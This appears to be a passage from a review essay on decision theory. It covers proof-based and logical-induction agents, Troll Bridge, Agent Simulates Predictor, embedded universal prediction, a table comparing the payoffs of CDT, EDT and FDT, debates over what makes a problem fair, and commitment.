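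Löb's theorem can also help an agent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code before playing. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. Because this conditional is itself provable, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so they do cooperate.

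Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended the result to FairBots that search only for proofs up to a certain length. He points out that two of them could run on separate computers and print their moves at the same moment. Neither would affect the other, but a FairBot could never cooperate while its opponent defected, so it would be wrong to treat the two moves as independent. The programs find this dependence themselves by searching for proofs, without anyone supplying a graph.

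FairBot is an example of a modal agent, a program whose action depends only on which statements about itself and its surroundings are provable. Barasz and colleagues used provability logic, which describes such programs exactly, to show that any two modal agents have well-defined moves against each other and that a computer can calculate these moves without searching through proofs. Two of the researchers wrote a program that does this and used it to check the paper's results.

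Modal UDT is the best-to-worst proof search expressed in this logic. Benja Fallenstein proved that, on any problem where the outcome provably depends only on which act the agent outputs, modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any modal agent, as long as it reasons from a strong enough set of true axioms. The requirement that the outcome depend only on the act is a mathematical counterpart of the idea that a fair problem should not reward an agent for how it reasons.

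The theorem is the clearest success of the proof-based approach, but it applies only to problems without probabilities. It leaves open which additional axioms an agent should adopt and how to play against agents who might respond to more than the act itself. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to any useful definition of the best modal agent in the prisoner's dilemma. One is that an opponent can reward a program for what it would do against some third program, so no program does best against every opponent.

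### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Most predictors are fallible, so an agent usually needs to estimate how likely an outcome is rather than prove that it will happen. Ordinary probability theory can't supply these probabilities, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. MacAskill mentions an argument that, for this reason, FDT's probabilities cannot exist.

Conditioning on an act also fails if the agent is certain what it will do. The probability of an outcome given an act is

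P(outcome | act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act),

and if the agent knows that it will not perform the act, this is 0/0. An agent that is uncertain about mathematics can remain uncertain about its own output and avoid dividing by zero. Some functional decision theorists hope to build a version of FDT on such probabilities, with no graph.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is a method for assigning these probabilities. It works like a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. Each day a theorem-prover outputs some newly proved sentences, and simple computer programs trade on any patterns they find. The method sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

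Over time, the price of every provable sentence approaches $1 and that of every refutable sentence approaches $0. Prices become sensible long before any proof arrives. If nobody can quickly find a pattern in a sequence of digits, the market eventually prices each possible value of a far-off digit at about 10 cents. If the digits do follow a pattern, traders who spot it will move the price before the theorem-prover reaches that digit.

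An agent can use these prices to estimate its utility conditional on each act and then choose the act with the highest estimate. This makes it behave much like an EDT agent, because its estimate for an act reflects everything it expects to be true if it performs that act, including the reasons it might have for performing it. In the cosmic ray problem, the agent could expect to take the $100 only if a ray had struck its brain, and so it could take the $1 instead.

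The five-and-ten problem also returns, as Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A trader can bet that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10. If the trader has enough money to move the price, the agent takes the $5 instead. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, so it is void, and the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. Markets correct false prices by taking money from the traders who bet on them, but this trader would lose money only if the agent took the $10.

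Garrabrant compares this with spurious proofs, and the attempted repair is also similar. In epsilon exploration, the agent performs every available act with some small probability, much as the chicken rule makes it perform any act it has ruled out. If it sometimes takes the $10 at random, traders who bet against the $10 lose money and the price recovers.

An agent that learns from random exploration can end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and earning less as a result. Suppose that the agent faces the problem repeatedly and nearly always takes one box. The predictor can forecast its usual choice but not its random experiments. When the agent occasionally takes both boxes, it finds the opaque box full and gets $1,001,000 instead of its usual $1,000,000. The agent concludes that taking both boxes pays better, so it switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty. When the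 agent now experiments with one box, it gets nothing, compared with $1,000 for two, so it keeps taking both. Because a random act is independent of the forecast, the agent cannot learn from it how the forecast depends on a deliberate choice.

### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge, a problem based on results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that neither repair is enough. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or stay put, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and that outcome is worth −10.

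For an agent that relies on proofs, the troll's rule is to blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent follows the chicken rule, and otherwise it crosses only if it can prove that crossing is worth more than staying. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

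1. Suppose that PA proves S and the agent crosses anyway.
2. It must have crossed either because PA also proved that crossing pays better or because the chicken rule applied.
3. In both cases PA proves that the agent does not cross. By tracing the program, PA also proves that it does. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10, as S states.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S. The agent concludes that crossing is disastrous and does not cross, although nothing would have happened to the bridge if it had.

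The version for an agent that uses probabilities needs no logic. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses as a random experiment. If the agent starts out pessimistic about crossing, it crosses only as an experiment, so every crossing it observes ends in an explosion. Its estimate for crossing stays at −10, so it never crosses deliberately, which would have been safe.

Whether arithmetic is consistent is independent of whether the agent crosses the bridge, so a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals would have to hold it fixed. An agent that gives inconsistency a probability of one in a million should then value crossing at almost 10. The cautious agent instead reasons that arithmetic would turn out to be inconsistent if it crossed, which is the same kind of mistake as giving up smoking to avoid having a lesion. The agent cannot prove that the bridge is safe, because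 PA cannot prove its own consistency, but this doesn't justify its reasoning.

### An agent that can calculate the forecast

Gary Drescher's problem Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has far less computing power than the agent. She can't run the agent's program, so she predicts its choice by reasoning about the program in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's program, and this extra knowledge can put it at a disadvantage.

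The agent simulates the predictor and learns what she forecast. It now treats the contents of the opaque box as known, and since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the contents are, it takes both. The predictor can work this out without simulating anything, because she knows that the agent will calculate her forecast and then take both boxes. She therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not calculate the forecast would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

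An FDT agent given a graph with an arrow from its decision function to the forecast would still take one box, because the predictor reasoned about that function. This holds even if the agent can easily reproduce her reasoning. But an agent that infers dependence from proofs or probabilities can no longer detect this dependence once it has calculated the forecast. It can then prove that taking one box yields nothing and that taking two yields $1,000.

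Dai noticed the same effect in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other, who has more computing power, can simulate her. Once the second player has calculated the first player's move, he is no longer uncertain about it, so there can be no correlation between their choices. He therefore defects, and the first player, expecting this, defects too. Both might have cooperated if the second player had remained uncertain about her move.

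Another participant in the discussion replied that simulating the other player is a crude method and that the second player could instead prove general facts about her. Dai answered that in his version of UDT the agent does not choose which methods its "mathematical intuition subroutine" uses. He added that simulation is sometimes clearly the right method, for example in rock-paper-scissors. He left the question on his list of unsolved problems.

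The loss looks stranger in a game that Vladimir Slepnev devised and Soares and Fallenstein describe. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise, neither gets anything. The human doesn't know the details of UDT but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her, sees the 9 and writes 1. She gets $9 because the agent can predict her and she can't predict it in detail. As in the race to commit, the player who takes the other's choice as given has to adapt to it.

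### Deciding before doing the calculation

Under UDT, an agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it held before any observation. One proposal is to treat calculations like observations. The agent would choose its policy from an earlier state, before it had worked out the forecast, and then follow that policy whatever it later calculated. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical updatelessness and list it as an open problem.

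In Agent Simulates Predictor, suppose the agent at first assigns a 90% chance that the forecast will match whichever policy it adopts. Taking only the opaque box, regardless of later calculations, has an expected value of $900,000, while taking both boxes has an expected value of $101,000, so the agent adopts the first policy. The predictor can follow this short reasoning, so she fills the opaque box. Even if the agent later calculates that the box is full, it still takes only that box.

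The result depends on when the agent chooses its policy:

| State from which the agent chooses | What it believes about the forecast | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very early | Has no idea that the forecast is related to its policy | Two boxes | $1,000 |
| Intermediate | The forecast probably matches its policy, whatever that is | One box | $1,000,000 |
| After simulating the predictor | Knows the forecast | Two boxes | $1,000 |

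Nobody has a general rule for finding the intermediate state. When it occurs depends on how much the predictor can compute, and an agent may face many predictors of different abilities. It may never occur if the agent can discover that the forecast tracks its policy only by calculating the forecast.

Waiting is also valuable because an agent that has done little mathematics has poor judgement about everything else. A policy can partly make up for this by including instructions such as "calculate the answer, then bet on it". But the agent must know enough early on to trust its later calculations, and to distinguish those it should act on from those it should ignore.

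In a variant of counterfactual mugging, an agent's decision depends on the starting point from which it chooses its policy. Omega replaces its coin with a distant digit of π and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that chooses its policy while giving "odd" a 50% probability pays, just as it would with a coin. An agent that has already calculated that the digit is odd refuses, because paying would gain it nothing.

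The agent can consider what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way. But there is no possible world in which the digit is even, and no natural point at which an agent has all its other knowledge without having learned any arithmetic. Standard UDT takes the prior as given, but an agent that is also updateless about mathematics must decide which mathematical facts its prior may contain.

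### Predicting oneself as part of the universe

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, a group based mainly at Google, proposed a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They say it captures some of FDT's core intuitions without using logical counterfactuals.

The theory extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, whereas an agent in the new theory considers complete "universes", programs that generate both its observations and its own acts. The agent updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation and each act. When it considers an act, it conditions on performing that act, which shifts probability towards universes in which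 it does so.

Suppose that such an agent is playing the twin prisoner's dilemma, and gives the four kinds of universe these probabilities:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 45% | 5% |
| Agent defects | 5% | 45% |

Conditional on its own cooperation, the agent gives its twin a 90% chance of cooperating. With the payoffs used earlier, its expected payoff is $900,000 if it cooperates and $101,000 if it defects. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment would give the twin a 50% chance of cooperating whether it cooperated or defected itself, so it would defect, expecting to gain $1,000. The first agent never has to suppose that a fixed function has a different output, because it is unsure which program it is running and might actually perform any act it considers.

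Meulemans and colleagues also explain where these linked beliefs come from. If an agent and another system in its environment share code, one program that describes both can be shorter than two separate descriptions combined. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the agent, 1,200 to describe its environment and 1,300 to describe both. Their similarity is then about 900 bits, up to a constant. The theory gives shorter programs more weight, so it favours universes that contain similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, this link between agent and environment is always present and can be arbitrarily strong.

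This gives a mathematical measure of how much two decision procedures have in common, which FDT lacks. It does not fully answer MacAskill's objection that there is no fact about which algorithm a system runs, since the lengths depend on the choice of programming language. It also does not distinguish predictions of the agent from other correlations. If the rows of the table stood for refraining and smoking, and the columns for the absence and presence of a lesion, an agent using the same calculation would refrain. Meulemans and colleagues call their theory a form of EDT and defend it as such, arguing that a decision is part of the universe's natural course, with no outside intervention for CDT to model.

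The agent also updates on what it sees before it acts, so it should take one box in Newcomb's original problem but both boxes when it can see that both are full. Meulemans and colleagues considered FDT and a version of EDT that evaluates whole policies, but set them aside because they are hard to formalise in this setting.

An agent can also fall into a known trap, in which it is so sure that departing from its usual behaviour would be evidence of living in a terrible universe that it never does so, and never learns whether it was right. For any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some set of beliefs of this kind provably makes that policy look best. Exploration could get the agent out of the trap, but random exploration can also disable it permanently.

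The agent's predictions can become accurate only if it gives some probability to the universe it inhabits, which contains the agent itself. Joint AIXI, which Cole Wyeth and Hutter proposed in the same year, also predicts acts and observations together, but in the version they study, the agent is not among the programs it considers. As a result, it fails to learn from some sequences of acts and observations. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a predictor that the programs it predicts can consult.

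No computer could run the resulting agents, and any practical approximation would probably violate the condition that makes their predictions reliable. The proof that they can predict one another also assumes that they all consult the same idealised predictor. None of them has more computing power than the others, so the theory does not cover an agent that can simulate a weaker predictor.

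## Whether drawing the distinction earns more

Even without a general method for computing dependence, we can give an agent the right graph for a simple problem and calculate what the agent earns. The table lists the results for the main problems so far. Each figure is an average over everyone who enters the problem, including those who never see a full box or never receive a letter. "EDT applied to policies" means choosing the policy that would be the best news, according to the probabilities the agent held before observing anything in the problem.

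| Problem | CDT | EDT | EDT applied to policies | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Death and the $1 coin | $0 | $499 | $499 | $499 |
| Death on Olympus | $0 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Boxes for sale at $1 | −$0.25 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Transparent Newcomb problem | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $990,010 |
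| Parfit's hitchhiker | −$990,000 | −$990,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,990 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $0 | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Mechanical blackmail | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Bomb | −$100 | −$100 | Almost $0 | Almost $0 |
| XOR blackmail | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Smoking lesion | $795,000 | $794,000 | $794,000 or $795,000 | $795,000 |
| Cosmic ray | $100 | $1 | $1 or $100 | $100 |
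| Unconditional threat | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

The smoking figures assume that one person in five has the lesion, and the Bomb figures assume that burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million. The blackmailer who makes forecasts is always right, and the EDT agent in the cosmic ray problem initially expects to take the $1.

### Which of FDT's ideas earns the money

No theory beats FDT in any of the fourteen rows, and FDT beats CDT in ten. Ordinary EDT does as well as FDT in the first five rows. To earn the money in those rows, an agent only has to treat the forecast, or the twin's choice, as varying with her own choice.

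FDT earns more than ordinary EDT in eight rows. In six of them, EDT earns as much as FDT once it chooses policies. The same change would not be enough for a CDT agent. If she picks a policy as she walks up to the transparent boxes, the predictor has already made the forecast, and her policy cannot causally affect it.

The smoking lesion and the cosmic ray are the only remaining rows in which FDT might gain by ignoring a correlation that policy-choosing EDT respects, and even there the gain is uncertain. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. A policy specifies what to do with and without a craving, so people with and without the lesion can have the same policy. Adopting "smoke if you crave it" is then not evidence of the lesion, so the EDT agent smokes. Unlike Eells's tickle defence, this reasoning doesn't also lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because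 her policy is evidence about the forecast. She gives up the $1,000 only if the lesion affects which policy people adopt, as in Neal's version of the problem.

In the cosmic ray problem, the answer depends on what "policy" means. A ray changes what the agent does but leaves her decision intact. If her policy is what she decides, adopting "take the $100" is no sign of a ray, so she takes the $100. If her policy is what she ends up doing, she takes the $1.

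Separating forecasts from other correlations earns more by itself only in the narrow set of cases where an independent event correlates with how people decide. Most of FDT's lead over CDT comes from letting forecasts vary with the choice, and most of its lead over EDT comes from choosing policies. The number of rows in the table doesn't show how often these differences matter, because philosophers invented most of these problems to make the theories disagree.

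### What counts as doing well

The table also relies on a particular measure of performance. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and he cites Levinstein and Soares as an example. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill finds several standards in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper alone.

One measure is how well the followers of each theory do on average. This is easy to observe, but it can credit a theory for good luck that the theory did not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest asking which theory one would want a beloved daughter to follow. MacAskill answers that if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. Learning that she refrains from smoking would be good news about her genes, but teaching her EDT would not change them, so this hope is a poor reason to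 teach it.

Demski prefers expected utility by the prior, the standard on which UDT is optimal by definition. The table comes closest to this one.

By this standard, whether an agent should act on evidence can depend on what the predictor does with it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias. Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails to anyone who would have paid on heads. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers what she would have done after those same practice tosses, she should pay only if they suggest that the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen, she should pay regardless of what she saw. In this problem, she should update on the practice tosses exactly when Omega does.

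MacAskill judges an act by whether it is best given what the agent now knows. By this standard, CDT beats FDT in five rows of the table: the transparent Newcomb problem, Parfit's hitchhiker, counterfactual mugging, mechanical blackmail and Bomb. Demski observes that some of these situations cannot arise for some agents. For example, if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, no FDT agent receives the letter, so we have no refusal to compare with a CDT agent's payment.

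### Judging acts and judging procedures

MacAskill suspects that FDT is an answer to a different question from CDT and EDT, and he finds it odd to compare the three as rivals. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. Similarly, in chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win does better to follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for judging acts directly. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would earn an agent the most over her life, and then call an act right if it follows from that procedure.

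If the question is which decision procedure is best, he doubts that the answer is FDT. The best procedure depends on the world, and FDT would not be the best in a world where its followers were burned at the stake. A human brain also couldn't do the calculations of any of these theories at every moment, so the best procedure for a person would be a collection of rough rules.

Demski answers the complaint that UDT gives no guidance about acts by arguing that it specifies what an agent should do in each state of information. UDT evaluates an act as the agent's response to that information, and scores the response by the prior. MacAskill finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper never mentions this standard.

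He proposes to keep CDT and apply it to everything, including characters and rules as well as acts. On this "global" version, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, but the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, at least if other people can tell what sort of person she is. Similarly, it can be right to be a hitchhiker who pays, even though paying is not the right act. However, agents who follow global CDT gain less from predictors than agents who follow FDT, because global CDT evaluates a character only by what that character causes. In retro blackmail, it does not recommend that the agent rewrite herself, since the researcher already has her old code. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* adds that global CDT also fails in a counterfactual mugging that the agent never anticipated, if the coin is deterministic.

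### Fair problems

For any decision theory, one can invent a problem in which it does badly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the act that comes first in the alphabet. It does badly on almost every problem, but it would do very well if a mind reader gave money only to its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does best in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor does not care how or why an agent takes one box.

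They admit that this definition is flawed. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, so the problem is fair by the definition. But unless the FDT agent can use a coin flip that her copy does not share, she always matches the copy and loses, while a CDT agent might escape. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from her own copy. They do not know how to find such a counterpart for every unfair problem, or whether one always exists. They say they lack even a formal account of what would make a decision theory optimal.

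MacAskill calls this a weak argument, since nobody has defined the class of problems or explained why it matters. He also thinks the claim to win the classic cases begs the question. Causal decision theorists say taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, and the dispute is about which calculation of expected utility is correct.

The argument resumed in mid-2026, after a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog attacked FDT on LessWrong. He argued that FDT is too poorly defined to recommend anything, and that what it supposedly recommends is often wrong. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* leaves the first objection to specialists and answers the second by stating more explicitly what makes a decision problem fair. The agent must know everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations of her there may be, and whoever simulates her may see only what she does, not which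 theory she follows.

In Newcomb's Revenge, one of the blogger's examples, an agent can take or leave $1,000, and she also gets $1,000,000 if a predictor expects that she would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent would take only one box there, so she gets $1,000, while a CDT agent would take both and gets $1,001,000. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that the predictor has to deceive the simulated agent to get this result. If the simulated agent knows that her answer will determine a payment in Newcomb's Revenge, FDT recommends taking both boxes, and the real FDT agent also gets $1,001,000.

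The post then argues that unfair problems cancel out. For every problem that deceives or targets FDT agents, there is a mirror image that does the same to CDT agents:

| Problem | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge, with a deceived simulation | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Its mirror image, which rewards one-boxers | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A gift to followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
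| A gift to followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If each problem has the same weight as its mirror image, both theories earn the same total across the last four rows. FDT then earns more overall because it earns more in Newcomb's problem.

Which theory earns more depends on which problems are paired. A causal decision theorist could say that the mirror image of Newcomb's problem is Newcomb's Revenge, since the first rewards one-boxers and the second rewards two-boxers. Across these two problems, FDT earns $1,001,000 and CDT earns $1,002,000. To rule out this pairing, someone has to decide beforehand that Newcomb's problem belongs in the class that has no mirror image, which the two sides dispute. One commenter defined fairness in a way that makes Newcomb's problem unfair, because the predictor punishes people for picking the act with the most useful effects.

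Another commenter challenged the CDT column with an argument much like Neal's about simulations. A CDT agent who might be inside the predictor's simulation also takes one box, so FDT no longer earns more than CDT.

### Choosing a theory for a whole population

Sjölander's paper of June 2026 offers a standard that doesn't mention fairness. He imagines an official who can influence how people decide, for example through education, and who wants them to be as well off as possible. The official compares theories by

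E(U(d)),

the average utility that people would have if everyone followed theory *d*. This avoids the trouble with the daughter and her genes, because the official sets the theory instead of observing who happens to hold it.

His main results depend on the assumptions that people have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to calculate, and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose.

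Under these assumptions he proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT. Both theories, as he defines them, use averages for the whole population, so each gives everyone the same advice. CDT picks the act with the best average effect, and no other theory that gives everyone the same advice can do better.

A third theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory (PDT), does better still. A PDT agent chooses the act she believes would be best for *her*. Suppose 60% of people would have a good life if they smoked and a bad one if they didn't, and the reverse is true of everyone else. Under CDT everyone smokes, so 60% have a good life. Under PDT each person does what suits her, so everyone has a good life. Sjölander proves that no theory can beat PDT under his assumptions. This is less surprising given his first assumption, that each PDT agent knows exactly what would happen to her under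 every act.

PDT agrees with FDT when nobody makes forecasts and both agents have the same knowledge. They differ in Newcomb's problem. A PDT agent holds the forecast fixed because her act does not cause it, so she takes both boxes. The proof no longer applies here. If the predictor can tell which theory people follow, a theory affects their wealth through the forecast as well as through their acts, which violates the second assumption.

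Let Δ be the increase in the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing when people follow CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander shows that CDT does better than EDT if

Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

If Δ is larger than that, EDT does better. He doesn't include FDT in the comparison, but he assumes that theories which recommend the same act lead to the same forecast, so FDT would score the same as EDT. With the usual 99% predictor, Δ is 0.98, and the official should teach people to take one box. A theory that tells people to randomise can beat both EDT and CDT if the forecast responds unevenly to how often they take two boxes.

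The official's standard therefore favours FDT over PDT when forecasts track people's theories closely. It doesn't refute the two-boxer, who can agree that schools should produce one-boxers and still take both boxes once the predictor has filled them.

### An evolutionary contest

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated populations of competing agents. In each generation, the agents played a game many times. The program then copied 1% of them, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with lower earners more likely to be removed. It also gave 0.1% of the population a new type at random.

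The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 1. The population began with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperated and agents who always defected. Topper treats the agents who always defected as CDT agents, since CDT recommends defecting in a single game. Before playing, each agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time.

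An FDT agent who sees the signal for another FDT agent reasons that her opponent will probably see the same signal and reach the same conclusion, so she cooperates. She defects against everyone else, including those who always cooperate. In the first generation, FDT agents earn an average of 6.8, CDT agents 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. In a run with 10,000 agents over 750 generations, FDT agents took over the population.

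When the signal was right no more than 60% of the time, FDT agents never cooperated and did no better than CDT agents. When it was right about 65% of the time, the FDT agents eventually dominated. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs.

Topper then started with CDT agents in a large majority. FDT agents still won within 1,500 generations, which he takes to show that they can invade a CDT population. But he found that FDT agents began to cooperate with one another only when the two groups were about equal in size, and that without mutation the ratio stayed near nine to one. Before they cooperated, FDT agents earned the same as CDT agents, so random mutation, which makes rare types more common, must have accounted for most of their rise to equal numbers.

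In the second game, 3,000 agents faced a transparent Newcomb problem with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. By Topper's formulas, an FDT agent averages 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT agents took over quickly, even when the population started with none. With random prizes and predictor accuracies, they dominated in three of six runs. The least accurate predictor in those three runs was right 68.9% of the time.

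These contests show that letting forecasts vary can earn agents more when they can read one another. They provide less evidence about FDT in particular, because Topper excluded EDT as flawed and unpopular. EDT agents could have used the same signals to cooperate with one another, and EDT applied to policies would also have taken one box in the second game.

Another weakness of the prisoner's dilemma is that it is unfair to CDT agents by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. FDT agents respond to a signal of the other player's type, not to a forecast of her act, so a CDT agent could not earn their cooperation by cooperating. The game also had no impostors who sent the FDT signal and always defected. An impostor would average 9.4 against FDT agents, who average 6.7 against one another, so impostors would spread until the signal was no longer worth trusting.

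### Would an agent keep its own theory?

A different test of a decision theory is whether an agent who used it to decide how to rewrite herself would keep it. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem would not, because she would make herself a one-boxer before the forecast if she could.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an FDT agent would keep her theory in any fair problem. Even after receiving a blackmail letter, she does not wish she could follow CDT for an hour, because in the hypotheticals she considers, an agent who would make that switch receives more letters.

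Demski and colleagues prove a version of this for UDT. In their terms, a property "tiles" if an agent who has it is not motivated to change it. Their model lets an agent rewrite her later responses, but for every policy that involves rewriting, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then behave as if it had done so.

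They then assume that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. This is their version of fairness, and without something like it, agents could be punished just for staying as they are. It follows that for any policy under which an agent rewrites herself, there is one under which she leaves herself alone and does at least as well. An agent who follows UDT 1.1 therefore has no reason to rewrite herself, because she already chooses her whole policy in one calculation.

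Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. If an agent settles everything in advance, she never has to trust a later self to think well. A realistic agent would leave some decisions for later, without knowing what they will be. Dai's first version of UDT works more like this, but he revised it because an agent who follows it can fail to coordinate with herself. Such an agent might well want to rewrite herself to remove this weakness.

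They prove that she would not want to if her situation poses no such coordination problem and several other conditions hold. One condition nearly requires her to know how good her later choice will be before she knows what it is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it. They present the proofs as sketches and only conjecture that these can be adapted to agents who are uncertain about mathematics.

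The proofs use probabilities conditional on the agent's policy, so they support EDT applied to policies at least as much as FDT. They also don't require separating forecasts from other correlations. Passing the test is weak evidence for a theory, since an agent whose only rule was never to change would pass. CDT's failure is more awkward, because it fails by its own standard. A defender of Global CDT would answer that the best theory to have need not be the correct theory for evaluating acts.

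### A theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, from July 2026, tries to turn that answer into common ground. Nearly everyone agrees that if a person could bind herself never to pay a blackmailer who predicts her choices, she should. The essay proposes covering all such cases at once with "the great commitment", in which a person resolves now to do whatever it would have been good to have bound herself to do. Decision theory can then remain the study of which acts are rational, while "commitment theory" is the study of when we should make our future selves act irrationally.

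The proposal separates two questions that FDT combines. The first is whether to evaluate options by conditional probabilities, causal effects or something else, and the second is whether to update on what one sees before choosing. In the earnings table, moving from CDT to EDT changes the answer to the first, and moving from EDT to EDT applied to policies changes the answer to the second. Most rows fit the author's view that EDT needs only the great commitment.

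It is less clear that people can make such a commitment. The author compares it to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which often works, and regards whether it works in harder cases as an empirical question. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* denied that people can generally do this. Someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow, and may treat the resolution only as advice. An agent who follows UDT does not have this problem, because nothing in her later reasoning conflicts with the policy.

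A reader of the essay wondered whether he had just committed to always demanding $9 in a $10 ultimatum game. If two people make the great commitment and each concludes that it would have been good to demand $9, they are back in the race to commit.

The author does not fully accept the proposal either, and offers it mainly as a way to talk to people who find FDT absurd. In the comments, Dai objected that we should not concede that we should make our future selves irrational until we have ruled out the simpler account that we should always do what is rational. The author suggested calling commitment a second facet of rationality. Dai still worried that this would persuade more people in the short run but leave them more confused about what rationality is.
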